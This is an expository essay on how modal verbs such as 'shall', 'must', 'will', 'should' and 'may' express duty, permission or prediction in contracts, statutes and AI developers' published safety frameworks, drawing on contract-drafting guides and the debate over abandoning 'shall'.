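# "Shall", "will", "should" and "may" as signs of obligation in legal texts and AI safety policies

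## What does a verb such as "shall" or "may" say about duty?

A modal verb is a helping verb, such as "shall", "must", "will", "should" or "may", that adds duty, permission, possibility or intention to the main verb of a sentence. In "the tenant shall pay the rent", "pay" names the act and "shall" makes it a requirement. Kimble, in *The Many Misuses of Shall*, an essay on legal drafting, distinguishes modal verbs from the helping verbs "be", "do" and "have" because a modal verb expresses either a human judgement about what is likely or some human control over what happens. Readers of statutes, contracts and company policies want these verbs to show who has to do what. But people also use the same verbs to make predictions, and the form of the verb doesn't show whether the writer meant a duty or a prediction.

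### Duty, prediction, likelihood and ability

Linguists call a modal verb "deontic" when it states what someone has to do, is free to do or must not do. "You must follow the instructions exactly" is deontic, and the requirement stands even if everyone ignores it. By contrast, a prediction such as "The pizza will be here soon" is wrong if no pizza comes. Both examples come from Oxford University Press' *The ABCs of modal verbs* (2021), which uses the label "epistemic" for both predictions and statements of likelihood, such as "The bridge could be icy", because they rest on what the speaker believes. Modal verbs that express ability are called "dynamic", as in "Marketa can speak fluent Czech".

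Most modal verbs fall under more than one label. The table gives two readings for each of the five verbs that matter most in legal and policy texts, with examples from Oxford University Press and *About Language* (Thornbury, 2017), a book for language teachers.

| Verb | Duty, permission or willingness | Belief about what is or will be so |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Owners shall maintain the premises. | We shall overcome. |
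| must | You must follow the instructions exactly. | You must be exhausted. |
| will | I'll give you a hand. | It will be a nice day. |
| should | You should wash your hands. | The pizza should be here soon. |
| may | You may borrow my book. | It may rain. |

Even these textbook examples are hard to classify. Thornbury classifies "We shall overcome" under predictability, but Kimble cites it as an expression of intense determination, and people who sing it probably mean both.

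A sentence with "may" can be ambiguous on its own, but context usually shows whether it means permission or possibility. Thornbury gives "She may run" two readings: perhaps she will run, or she has permission to. "The bank may close the account" grants a power in the account terms but reports a risk in a news story about fraud. When a company writes "we may pause the release" about itself, the permission reading adds little, because the company doesn't need its own permission, and the possibility reading commits it to nothing. The sentence can still be useful as notice to customers that a pause could happen.

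"Will" is harder to interpret because the grammar permits several readings. In a company manual, a customer could read "The safety team will review each test report" as a promise, and a manager planning next month's workload could read it as a forecast. A new employee would probably read it as a description of routine, as in "a dog will bark at the postman."

Philosophers of language describe the problem as a gap between content and force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future". The content is clear, but it doesn't determine the force, which is whether the speaker is predicting, commanding or threatening.

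The same entry retells a story, derived from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, to show why the difference matters. A man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in the cart. At the checkout, the two lists match. If the cart had differed from the lists, the husband would have had to change the cart, whereas the detective would have had to change the list. "We will test every model before release" can be a forecast, like the detective's list, or a commitment, like the shopping list. If it is a forecast and the company skips a test, the sentence was mistaken and the company should correct it. If it is a commitment, the sentence needs no correction and the company is at fault.

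### Why duty and the future share their verbs

The overlap between obligation and future time is an accident of history. The earliest English had no grammatical way to mark the future. According to the Surrey Morphology Group's *Today's vocabulary, tomorrow's grammar*, "shall" began as Old English "sceal", to owe, as one owes money. It came to mean obligation in general, as in "thou shalt not kill", and then simply marked future time. "Will" began as "wyllan", to wish or want. It came to mean that someone intended to do something, or at least did not object, and eventually lost that meaning too, so a speaker can now say "I don't want to do it, but I will anyway" without contradiction.

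If people want to do something, or owe it, they will quite likely do it, so speakers repeatedly use words for wanting or owing to talk about the future. After enough repetition, children learning the language take such a word for a future marker. A Greek verb meaning "want" changed in the same way, and a Basque word for "need" has changed similarly.

In 1653 John Wallis codified a rule that the plain future takes "shall" after "I" and "we" and "will" after all other subjects, and that swapping the two adds emphasis. In an old joke, a drowning Frenchman cries "I will drown; nobody shall save me!" and his English companions let him drown because they think he wants to. The Surrey Morphology Group doubts that the rule ever matched how people spoke, and Kimble notes that H. W. Fowler, who believed in it, needed 21 pages to explain it. Kimble tells legal drafters to forget the rule, since they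 write mostly in the third person, where "shall" survives with a meaning close to "must". When a company writes as "we", Wallis's rule would make "we will test" the emphatic form and "we shall test" the plain future, but hardly any reader today would understand them that way.

"Should" was originally the past tense of "shall", which helps to explain why it now sounds like advice. Bybee argues in *The Semantic Development of Past Tense Modals in English* that a past modal leaves open whether the act ever happened and whether the obligation still holds. Speakers used that vagueness for hypothetical cases ("if certain conditions were met, I should...") and later dropped the conditions, but "should" still suggested that some of them were unmet. It therefore expresses a weak obligation. "I should mail this today" leaves room for not mailing it, while "I have to mail this today" does not.

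### Rules for others and promises about oneself

When a legislature writes that a landlord shall maintain the common areas, it makes a rule that someone else has to obey, whereas in "We will test our models" the author is also the one who has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes a thirteenth-century passage in which Aquinas makes this comparison, saying that a person directs what others are to do by commanding and what he himself is to do by promising.

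A promise normally needs a second party. Roman law had a spoken formula for promises in which one side asked "Will you convey?" and the other answered "I will convey". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the person who receives a promise gains temporary authority over the other's conduct in that one matter, so the promisor cannot cancel the promise alone. But someone who only decides on Monday to go running on Wednesday can drop the plan without asking anyone. English uses "I will" for both promises and decisions, so a reader of "we will test" may be unable to tell whether the company is making a promise or reporting its current plan.

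According to Bybee, speakers commonly use verbs such as "will" in the first person to make promises and state intentions, and listeners can expect them to follow through. In the third person, these verbs report someone else's promises and intentions. "We will" therefore does raise an expectation. Kimble describes a similar view from the drafting teacher Barbara Child, who prefers "will" to "shall" in contracts because, in her view, statutes give orders whereas contracts state what the parties have agreed to. A drafter can check such a "will" by replacing it with "promises to" or "agrees to". The check works well for contracts because the parties have agreed to something. For a document that a company issues alone, it mostly restates the question of whether "will" makes a promise.

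Safety frameworks are documents of that kind, in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A framework usually names levels of capability that would be dangerous, tests to show whether a model has reached one, and what the developer does if it has, which may mean tighter security, restrictions on use or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal and dates the first framework to September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve developers had done so, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Outsiders read the verbs closely partly because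 they have little other evidence of what a developer has promised. Zhu (2026) observes in *Silent Revision* that regulators, auditors and the public consult the text to find this out. The wording also varies in ways that seem to matter. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the twelve attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions, including a pause in development.

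Public rules about these frameworks use the same verbs to impose requirements on developers. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, states that a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "Signatories will". That "will" looks like the one in a company's own "we will", but it sets a requirement for every company that signs, and no single signatory can reword it as a developer can reword its own framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Revision is reasonable in a young field, and a company may well learn that it set a threshold badly. Still, a developer that rewrites "we will" to match what it now does is treating the sentence as a description of its conduct, and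 readers who took it as a commitment will feel let down.

Anyone comparing frameworks therefore has to interpret their wording. To trace how 710 commitments changed between versions, Zhu ranked them on a scale from "must" down to "may". Zhu put present-tense statements of practice at the top, reasoning that organisations use the present tense in policy documents to state standing commitments. That is a defensible reading of "we evaluate every model", but a more sceptical reader could take it to describe what the company happens to do this year.

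### Meaning, enforceability and conduct

What a sentence means, whether the law enforces it and whether its author does what it says are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

What people say can differ from what they do, most obviously when they make an insincere promise. Someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch but doesn't intend to go has still made a promise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on speech acts. Failing to appear doesn't turn the promise into a forecast. Modal verbs also don't imply that anyone completed the act, as Bybee notes, so even the strongest modal verb is no evidence that it was done. "She managed to test the model" entails a test, but "she must test the model" and "she will test the model" do not.

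Whether an obligation can be enforced depends on institutions outside the sentence that states it. Hobbes thought words were too weak to restrain ambition and greed without the fear of some coercive power, and on his account the law supplies that fear. Many clear promises, such as a promise to have lunch, cannot be enforced in court. This is changing for safety frameworks, because Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework. However, Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Part of that uncertainty presumably comes from what the frameworks' sentences mean, because a developer can hardly violate a sentence that only said it might do something.

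*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment of whether developers comply with their frameworks has been limited so far, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. Stelling and colleagues add that the text of a framework can mislead, because a company that promises less in public may have stronger internal controls, and vice versa. The closest evidence on compliance concerns earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards and risk management, cites research that found companies had kept these commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which help people identify AI-made content, and worst on securing model weights against theft.

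## How do drafting guides sort the language of duty, choice, policy and intention?

Drafting guides reduce the ambiguity of modal verbs by giving each verb a fixed use. One of the most detailed schemes comes from Kenneth Adams, an American consultant who trains lawyers to write contracts and wrote *A Manual of Style for Contract Drafting* (5th ed., 2023). Adams tells drafters to decide first whether a sentence imposes a duty, gives someone a choice, states a rule of the contract or does something else, and then to look up the verb form for that category. The table follows the chart in Adams Drafting's *Categories of Contract Language*, with some examples shortened.

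| Category | Verb form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | agree (opening words only) | The parties therefore agree as follows: |
| Performance | hereby + present tense | Acme hereby purchases the Assets from Jackson. |
| Obligation on a party that is the subject | shall | Acme shall purchase the Shares from Hughes. |
| Any other obligation | must | The Closing must take place at Acme's offices. |
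| Discretion | may | Schmidt may transfer the Shares to Lee. |
| Prohibition | shall not | The Customer shall not modify the Equipment. |
| Policy already in effect or with a fixed date | present tense | New York law governs this agreement. |
| Policy that depends on a future event | will | This agreement will terminate upon the closing of a Qualified IPO. |
| Condition | "if" + present tense, or "to ..." + must | If Jones ceases to be employed, the Option will terminate. |
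| Declaration | states, acknowledges | Acme states that the Equipment is listed on schedule A. |
| Intention | intends that ... will | The parties intend that the Consultant will be an independent contractor. |
| Recommendation | recommends, advises, encourages | The Company recommends that the Participant consult a legal adviser. |

In these guides, "policy" means a rule that takes effect because the parties agreed to it, so nobody has to do anything to comply. Language of performance covers acts that the parties carry out by signing. "Acme hereby purchases the Assets" makes the purchase immediately, whereas "Acme shall purchase the Assets" obliges Acme to make it later. In a New York Law Journal column, Adams (2007) notes that some drafters write "Acme agrees to assign its rights to the Patent" to impose a duty, while others write it to transfer the rights at once, and that this confusion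 can lead to litigation.

A declaration can also look like an obligation when it concerns the future. Martorana (2015), in *The Nuts & Bolts of Contract Drafting*, imagines a girl who "represents and warrants" to her father that she will not whine at the dinner table. If she whines, her statement was inaccurate, but she has not breached a duty. "Caroline shall not whine at the dinner table" would impose a duty. The difference can affect how much money someone recovers, because agreements for the purchase of a business often cap compensation for certain inaccurate statements but not for broken obligations.

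Adams acknowledges that the categories are his own design, not rules of grammar. He started from standard English and adjusted it until each category could have its own verb form. One adjustment is his use of "shall". In Adams Drafting's *Revisiting Use of "Shall" in Contract Drafting*, he concedes that it departs from the standard English he otherwise recommends, but defends it because it gives drafters one more verb form.

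Adams also limits the scheme to business contracts, which normally use the third person. His 2007 column advises against using "shall" at all in a contract written with "we" and "you", such as a letter agreement. A reader therefore cannot use the table to classify "we will" in a company's policy unless the writer chose the verb from the same table.

### Why "shall", "must" and "will" get different jobs

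Adams allows "shall" only where the subject of the sentence is the contract party that owes the duty. His main reason is that such a sentence shows who has to act. "The Company shall reimburse the Consultant for all authorized expenses" identifies the Company as the payer. Adams compares it with three looser versions that do not name the payer: the consultant "shall be reimbursed", "shall be entitled to be reimbursed" or "shall receive reimbursement".

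A rule that doesn't name who must act can lead to disputes. *Shall, Must, May*, Russell's study of the logic of legal obligation, describes a case in which petrol leaked from an underground tank at a filling station in Alberta. The fire code required that "all reasonable steps shall be taken" to recover the liquid. The landowner, the tenant, the station's operator and the owner of the petrol each argued that the duty fell on one or more of the others.

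Adams uses "must" for duties that are hard to attach to a party. A closing, the meeting at which the parties complete a sale, cannot owe a duty, so it "must take place" at Acme's offices. An arbitrator can owe duties but has not signed the contract, so the arbitrator "must issue the award" within 20 days. Adams thinks nobody could reasonably read "must" as imposing a stronger or weaker duty than "shall". That seems right for lawyers who know the scheme, but other readers might well read "must" as stronger.

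Even with "must", a contract cannot bind people who are not parties to it, and Martorana tells drafters not to pretend that it can. In one of his examples, the parties hire accountants under a separate letter in which the accountants themselves agree to the procedure. Adams's chart offers the alternative "Parent shall cause Sub to sell the Widget Assets", which puts the duty on a company that the other side can sue. Adams hasn't always used "must" for the closing. In *The New New Rules of Drafting (Part Two)*, Adams (2002) rewrote "The Closing shall take place" as "The parties shall hold the Closing".

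Adams uses "will" for rules whose effect depends on an event that may never happen or has no known date. An agreement "terminates" on 31 December but "will terminate" if the company sells its shares to the public. In his scheme, "This agreement will terminate" does not commit anyone to do anything. He rejects "will" for duties because it would then have to express both duty and future time, which is the fault people find with "shall".

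Other guides choose differently between "will" and the present tense. Georgetown Law's *Tips for Achieving Clarity in Contract Drafting* (2018) writes "This Agreement will be governed by" the law of Delaware, where Adams would use the present tense. The legal lexicographer Bryan Garner uses the present even for uncertain events, as in a clause quoted in *Avoiding shall when expressing policies* (Cooney, 2024), which says that if a court finds one provision unenforceable, the rest "remains fully enforceable". Even specialists don't share one rule for "will", though these differences are unlikely to mislead anyone.

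"May" has the least disputed meaning of these verbs. Cooney (2023) reports in *"May" for granting discretion* that experts who disagree about the other verbs agree that "may" grants a choice. Martorana, an exception, would replace it with "is permitted to" everywhere, because phrases such as "purchase orders that Key Customers may submit" can express either permission or possibility.

Martorana adds that a permission has no effect unless something would otherwise forbid the act. In his example, a father tells his son that he is permitted to eat broccoli or spinach with dinner, and the son chooses chocolate pudding. The son breaks no rule, because the father permitted two foods without forbidding any others. "We may pause the release" likewise has no effect as a permission, because nothing would otherwise forbid the pause.

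### The has-a-duty test

A drafter can check a "shall" by replacing it with "has a duty to". "Acme has a duty to purchase the Shares" makes sense, so the "shall" passes. Adams Drafting's *Here's How the "Has a Duty" Test Works* goes through sentences that fail. An agreement has no duty to be governed by Ruritanian law, and rent has no duty to be paid by the tenant. "Acme shall be granted the License" is a little harder because Acme can owe duties, but it fails because someone else has to grant the license.

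Kimble calls a "shall" that imposes no duty a false imperative, and traces it to the belief that a document meant for the future needs the future tense. One kind states a legal result, as in "The law of Michigan shall govern this contract", which should read "governs". The other appears in a conditional or relative clause, as in "If the tenant shall not pay the rent on time", which should read "does not pay". Cooney explains why the present tense works better with the example of a snowstorm that delays a carrier four years after the contract was signed. Someone reading the contract that day wants to know whether the carrier is liable now, and "The Carrier is not liable" answers that question.

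It isn't always clear whether an imperative is false. Kimble's example is "There shall be created a Department of Plain English." If the statute itself creates the department, the sentence needs the present tense. If an official has to create it, the drafter should name the official and keep "shall".

Most false imperatives do no harm, but borrowers in one mortgage case tried to exploit one. The lender could demand full repayment if the borrower "shall convey away said premises". The borrowers had transferred the property voluntarily and argued, unsuccessfully, that the clause applied only to a transfer they had a duty to make. Kimble thinks the argument was strained, but notes that a drafter who had tried "must" there would have seen at once that the verb was wrong.

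Drafters often misuse "shall". Cooney counted 78 uses of the word in a publishing contract and judged 44 of them, or 56%, incorrect. Of those, 22 appeared in clauses that gave someone a choice, such as "the Publisher shall have the right to terminate". One of these clauses gave the publisher an "unqualified right", which invites a lawyer to argue that the other rights were qualified. *Bryan Garner on Words* similarly estimates that limiting "shall" to duties would mean replacing 40 to 80% of its uses in legal forms generally.

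Some sentences pass the test of replacing "shall" with "has a duty to" when they shouldn't. "The auditors shall submit the report" passes even if the auditors never signed the contract and so aren't bound by it. "The services that Acme shall provide" also passes, but if the phrase only defines the scope of the work, the drafter should write "provides". Kimble adds the example "A child shall undergo vaccination before age six", which is grammatical but puts the duty on the child, when the legislature presumably meant to put it on the parents.

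The test of replacing "shall" with "has a duty to" can fail when the subject is negative. Garner gives the example "no person shall enter the building without first signing the roster". The replacement produces "no person has a duty to enter the building without first signing", which forbids nothing. "Shall" means "may" here, because the rule denies permission. If the drafter writes "A person shall not enter" instead, the test works, with "has a duty not to" as the replacement.

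Conditions are the hardest sentences to sort because they often read as duties. Adams uses a clause under which Widgetco "shall submit any Dispute Notice to Acme" within five business days of receiving an invoice. The clause passes the has-a-duty test, but Acme would have little reason to sue Widgetco for not disputing an invoice. Acme wants late disputes to fail, so the clause should begin "In order to dispute any invoice, Widgetco must submit ...". Adams therefore recommends also asking whether a lawsuit for breach would make sense.

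Kimble describes a case in which this distinction decided whether a farmer could be paid. Rain had damaged the farmer's tobacco, and he ploughed the stalks under before his insurer inspected them. His policy stated that the stalks "shall not be destroyed until the Corporation makes an inspection". If those words were a promise, the insurer had to pay but could claim damages for the breach. If they were a condition, it owed him nothing. The court read them as a promise, because the law disfavours readings that make people forfeit their rights. Kimble doubts that "must" would have changed the result. He recommends stating instead that the insurer isn't liable for the loss if the farmer destroys the stalks before the inspection. A court then wouldn't have to infer the consequence from the verb.

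### Older schemes give the same verbs other jobs

George Coode, an English barrister, sorted verbs this way long before Adams, in an analysis published in 1843 as an appendix to a report on taxation for Parliament. According to Russell, Coode held that every legal sentence either gives someone a right, power or privilege or imposes an obligation. Each sentence therefore needs a "legal subject", the person affected, and a "legal action", what that person may or shall do. It can also state when the rule applies and what has to happen first. In one of Coode's examples, a parish overseer who believes that a county tax has wronged the parish may appeal after giving 14 days' notice.

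Coode allowed only "may" and "shall", with their negatives, and insisted that nobody could imagine a case that needed anything else. His scheme has no place for a sentence such as "New York law governs this agreement", which gives no one a right and obliges no one directly. The Commonwealth's *The Basic Elements of a Legislative Sentence*, a chapter from a manual for statute drafters, still teaches his concepts of legal subject and legal action. But its examples impose duties with "must" and state legal consequences in the present tense, as in "is void".

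Coode also wrongly implied that "may not" gives permission to refrain. As Russell points out, "You may not smoke" forbids smoking. When "may" expresses possibility, the "not" applies to the main verb instead, as in "They may not bother to come if it's wet". "We may not release the model" can therefore be a prohibition or a remark about what might happen.

Reed Dickerson, whom Kimble describes as the patriarch of modern drafting, used four terms:

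- "is entitled to" creates a right
- "may" gives discretionary authority
- "shall" creates a duty
- "must" creates a mere condition, as in "To be eligible to occupy the office of mayor, a person must ..."

Kimble objects to "mere". Dickerson mostly had statutes in mind, where failing to qualify for something is less serious than disobeying a command. In a contract, missing a condition can have worse consequences than breaking a promise, as it nearly did for the tobacco farmer. Adams would also object to "is entitled to", for the reason he gives in the reimbursement example. Still, the scheme has lasted. CALI's *Drafting Contracts Using 'Shall', 'May' and 'Must'*, a lesson for American law students, teaches "shall" for obligation, "may" for authorisation and "must" for conditions.

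Elmer Driedger, Dickerson's counterpart in Canada, also used "must" for conditions. His example was "The owner must sign the application." Nobody compels the owner to sign, but an unsigned application will fail. He used "must" as well in commands that don't name who has to act, such as "The brief must include a summary of argument." He kept "shall" in direct commands because "must" only reports a duty. Anyone can say that motorists must drive on the right, he wrote, because the legislature has said that they shall. Martorana uses "must" in a similar way in contracts. In a clause that begins "If companies must pay an excise tax", the duty comes from tax law and the contract only refers to it.

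Barbara Child accepted Dickerson's "shall" and "must" for legislation but switched to "will" for duties in contracts. Kimble objects that a contract sometimes needs "will" for the plain future too, as when an employee understands that she "will learn confidential information" in her job but doesn't promise to learn it.

Driedger's sentence about the owner means very different things under different schemes. Dickerson and Driedger would both read it as a condition. In the Commonwealth manual's style, it imposes a duty, and an owner who doesn't sign breaks the rule. A reader who knew that the drafter followed Adams would conclude either that signing is a condition or that the owner is not a party to the contract. Coode would have said that the verb does not belong in an enacting sentence. Similarly, Child treats "Acme will deliver the goods" as a promise, while Adams considers it a misuse of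 "will".

*Shall Must Go* (2022) argues for abandoning "shall", partly on the grounds that the distinctions drawn by Dickerson and Driedger are difficult to apply and that most lawyers have ignored them. Kimble more modestly advises drafters who want "shall" and "must" to mean different things to define them in the document. Michigan Bar Journal (2017) reports similar advice about "will" from one commentator, who accepts the word for duties if the contract defines it to mean "is required" and calls the definition "cheap insurance against a creative trial counsel."

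### A loosely drafted clause, sorted and rewritten

Suppose that Acme, a software developer, hires a laboratory called Beta to test a product before release, and that someone in a hurry drafts this invented clause:

> Beta shall be given access to the Product. The Report shall be delivered within 30 days. Acme shall have the right to comment on the Report, but comments shall be submitted within ten days. If the Report shall identify a Critical Fault, release shall be postponed. Beta shall be an independent contractor. This agreement shall be governed by New York law. Beta should keep a record of its tests. Acme aims to publish the Report.

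None of the clause's eight uses of "shall" correctly imposes a duty on the subject of its sentence. Under Adams's categories, one use serves no function, and the others serve five different functions.

| Wording | Category | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Beta shall be given access | Obligation, on Acme | Acme shall give Beta access to the Product. |
| The Report shall be delivered | Obligation, probably on Beta | Beta shall deliver the Report to Acme no later than 30 days after receiving access. |
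| Acme shall have the right to comment | Discretion | Acme may comment on the Report. |
| comments shall be submitted | Condition | To have Beta consider its comments, Acme must submit them no later than ten days after receiving the Report. |
| If the Report shall identify | False imperative | If the Report identifies a Critical Fault, |
| release shall be postponed | Obligation, on Acme | Acme shall postpone release until it has corrected the fault. |
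| Beta shall be an independent contractor | Intention | The parties intend that Beta will be an independent contractor. |
| shall be governed | Policy | New York law governs this agreement. |

Three uses of "shall" remain, each with a new subject. Most of the drafter's work was deciding what the original had left open, namely when the 30 days start, how long a postponement lasts, and whether the deadline for comments is a condition or an obligation. As a condition, the deadline means that Acme's late comments don't count, whereas an obligation would put Acme in breach for commenting on day eleven, which neither side is likely to want. A reader of the original text alone could guess at these answers but couldn't derive them from the verbs.

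The last two sentences of the clause are still there, and Adams's chart contains neither "should" nor "aims to".

### Where "should" and "aims to" fit

If Acme only wants to give advice, "Beta should keep a record of its tests" belongs under recommendation and becomes "Acme recommends that Beta keep a record of its tests". Adams keeps this category for a party with more bargaining power that wants to avoid a later dispute by pointing out something the other side might miss. But the drafter may have used "should" as a polite way to state a duty. Lawyers have also used "shall" to mean "should", which is one of five meanings Black's Law Dictionary gives for "shall" in legal writing, according to University of Texas' *Should You Use "Shall"?* (2023).

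Kimble suggests that a statute could define "should" as "has a duty to" and penalize violations without invalidating the resulting decision. That would make "should" stronger than advice. Without such a definition, nobody would expect a penalty for ignoring it.

"Acme aims to publish the Report" is closest to language of intention, because it states a goal without promising to reach it. The match is imperfect because Adams arrived at the category through a different problem. In *Language of Intention?*, Adams was looking for a way to write that a consultant is an independent contractor and not an employee. An obligation made no sense. Language of policy didn't work because the parties can't settle the question by agreement, since the answer depends on how they actually work together. The consultant also couldn't declare it as a fact at the outset. That left "The parties intend that the Consultant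 will be an independent contractor". Adams thought the sentence still worth including because courts may consider the parties' own view as one factor among several.

Adams's "intend" thus marks an outcome that the parties cannot bring about just by agreeing to it. Publishing a report is different because Acme has the power to do it. "Aims to" can be evasive when a company uses it for something within its control, since the company could have promised to do it. The same wording may be honest when the aim is to prevent every misuse of a product, because the company cannot fully control that result and a promise would be rash.

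A commenter on Adams's article, who signs as Chris, describes using "intends" for the first kind of case. When a client wants to give the other side some comfort without committing to any level of effort, Chris writes that the company "intends to promote" the other company's services. The statement has some legal value, because a company that never had the intention could face a claim for fraud. But the company stays free to change its mind, and Chris sometimes adds a duty to tell the other side if it does. This is probably the closest contract lawyers come to "aims to" as organisations use it in their own policies. It also suggests that a reader can hold the writer only to having had the aim at the time of writing.

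Someone who wants more than that can ask for a duty to try. Chris recommends this for goals outside the parties' control, such as getting a neighbour to grant a right of way. The contract can then state what efforts each party will make. Acme's sentence could become "Acme shall use reasonable efforts to publish the Report", and Beta could then complain if Acme did nothing. But the drafter has to choose the new verb carefully. When another commenter proposed that a company "in good faith will consider" hiring someone, Adams replied that this could only be an obligation, and that an obligation to consider would be unenforceable, like an obligation to agree.

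## Should drafters give up "shall"?

Adams keeps "shall" for one narrow use, but many specialists want drafters to stop using the word. In 1992 a journal of legal writing published Kimble's essay on its misuses and a reply, *Shall Must Go*, by Michèle Asprey, an Australian writer on plain legal language. Garner later took Asprey's side, while Adams has spent years defending "shall" for business contracts. *Shall We Strive for More Clarity and Remove Shall from Our Contracts?* (Andersen, Berlenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes two positions. Under the "ABC rule", named after the Australian, British and Canadian drafters who first proposed it, drafters don't use "shall". Under the "American rule", they use it only to mean "has a duty to".

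### Public usage and lawyers' misuse

Asprey argues that hardly anyone outside the law uses "shall", so ordinary readers don't understand the special way lawyers use it. There is good evidence that the word is rare outside the law. Kimble cites a leading grammar that calls it infrequent as a marker of the future, and James Thurber's remark that men who use it west of the Appalachians "twirl canes and eat ladyfingers". The claim about readers is weaker, because Asprey cites no test of them and people often understand words they would never say. Most readers of the Ten Commandments, for example, must have understood "thou shalt not kill" as a command rather than a prediction.

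Adams partly concedes the point. In a 2014 article for Australian Corporate Lawyer, he says he wouldn't put "shall" in a consumer document. But readers of business contracts see the word constantly.

Asprey also complains that lawyers misuse "shall", and nobody in the debate denies it. In Adams Drafting's *"Shall"—This Time It's Personal*, Adams describes showing seminar audiences 17 contract provisions that each use the word differently. He thinks only the first is right. His remedy is to teach lawyers to use "shall" properly, whereas Garner, in *Shall We Abandon Shall?*, favours dropping it because he thinks lawyers as a group cannot realistically master its subtleties.

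Garner's best evidence against "shall" comes from his work as style consultant to the committee of federal judges that oversees American court rules. Starting in the 1990s, the judges experimented with limiting "shall" to duties, then decided to remove it. Adams thinks Garner is too pessimistic about lawyers, because they can check a "shall" simply by replacing it with "has a duty to". But in *On Rehabilitating "Shall"* (Adams Drafting), he expects most drafters to go on overusing the word indefinitely, and says he doesn't have to follow the herd. Both could be right, since Garner is asking what a whole profession can manage and Adams is asking what one careful drafter can do. For a document that many people will write and revise, the judges' experience is probably the better guide.

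### What replacing "shall" achieves

Asprey would use "must" for every duty, "will" for the simple future, and the present tense for nearly everything else, as in "An event of default occurs if the borrower sells the shares." In her experience, choosing the right word is usually easy once "shall" is gone.

Kimble thinks the best argument for giving up "shall" is that drafters would have to choose between "must" and "may". He describes an ordinance under which junkyard licences "shall be issued by the Supervisors" after an application. A court held that the supervisors had no duty to license someone who ran a junkyard improperly. A drafter making that choice would have had to consider such applicants, and might have written that the supervisors must issue the licence unless they have reasonable grounds to think the applicant irresponsible.

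The committee revising the federal court rules faced a similar choice over Rule 56, which lets a judge decide a civil case without a trial. The old text used "shall". The restyled version used "should" because the committee thought judges had limited discretion to refuse judgment even when a party met the requirements. Garner, who remembers the replacement as "may", says it caused so much rancour that the committee went back to "shall" and left the courts to decide whether the rule was mandatory. Giving up "shall" exposed an unsettled question, as Kimble predicted, but the drafters couldn't settle it, so the ambiguous word was useful to them.

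A drafter can also replace "shall" without considering what the sentence needs to establish. A commenter on Adams Drafting's post about rehabilitating "shall" gives the example "A quorum shall exist". Changing it to "A quorum must exist" leaves open what happens when too few directors attend. The commenter's rewrite, "Acts of the board are void unless a quorum votes on the action", specifies the consequence and uses neither verb.

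Kimble also doubts that "must" would much reduce litigation. In the hundred cases he read, the courts had more trouble deciding how strong a duty "shall" imposed, and what followed from a breach, than dealing with misplaced uses of the word. They seemed as willing to soften "must" as "shall". Asprey agrees that "must" shows the degree of compulsion no better than "shall".

Parties do litigate over "must", though in one Australian case the court found the obligation clear. Johnson's *When One Word Costs Millions* describes the case, a 2026 decision of the Supreme Court of Queensland on contracts for unbuilt apartments. A clause said that the developer "must establish the Scheme, register the Plan and effect Settlement" by a certain date. After the date passed, the developer tried to terminate the contracts and argued that the court should not read the clause literally. The judge held that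 the clause imposed an unambiguous obligation and that the developer could not rely on its own failure to meet it.

Opponents of "shall" often cite its entry in *Words and Phrases*, a reference work that summarises how courts have interpreted particular words. Kimble counted 76 pages on "shall" in 1992, and *Once More unto the Breach* (Busk, 2017) puts the figure at more than 120. The length of the entry shows that people keep litigating over the word, but not that another word would cause fewer disputes, since any word that appears in almost every statute and contract will have a long entry. Kimble himself suggests that "must" has produced fewer cases because it is less common.

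### Defining the verbs instead

For documents with many procedural or administrative rules, Kimble suggests keeping several verbs and defining them. In his sample definitions for legislation, breaching a "must" invalidates the proceedings, while breaching a "shall" normally brings a penalty but leaves the proceedings valid. In his sample definitions for contracts, "must" marks a condition, and "shall" or "will" means "promises to".

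Asprey objects that a drafter who defines "shall" and "must" would also have to define "may", "will", "is" and "has", and that the list would never end. This seems overstated, since Kimble's samples define only three or four words and he wants such definitions only in some documents. Her second objection, that a definition can give a familiar word an unfamiliar meaning, is more serious. If "will" is defined as "promises to", the drafter can no longer use it for the future. She also opposes on principle any solution that requires defining everyday words.

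Adams shares some of these doubts. When a commenter on Adams Drafting described a contract that defined "will" as an obligation, Adams replied that the definition couldn't work because contracts also use "will" for future events. He also points out that a definition does not help if the drafter then uses the verb differently.

Some evidence suggests that readers ignore definitions of everyday verbs. The Department of Finance's *Guidance for clarity of language* (2020), which covers Australian government policy documents, reports that readers took "should" to state a requirement even where the document defined it as good practice. Smaller organisations with few resources for compliance were particularly likely to do so. The Department gives no figures for how common the mistake was. It now advises writers to avoid both "should" and "shall".

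Courts don't always follow a general definition of "shall". Lewenstein (2022) notes that the law in Minnesota and almost everywhere else defines or recognises "shall" as mandatory, yet state and federal courts have also read it as "may", "will", "should" and "is". A definition in the document itself may well carry more weight, because the people who wrote the rule also wrote the definition.

### "Will" or "must" for contract duties

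Critics of "shall" disagree about what should replace it in contracts. Asprey wants "must" in both contracts and statutes. Garner prefers "will" for an ordinary contract between two parties and "must" for the duties of a consumer who can't negotiate the terms.

| Type of sentence | Asprey | Garner | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract party's own duty | must | will; must for consumers | shall |
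| A requirement whose subject does not bear the duty | must | must | must |
| A legal result that depends on a later event | present tense | usually present tense | will |
| A rule already in effect | present tense | present tense | present tense |

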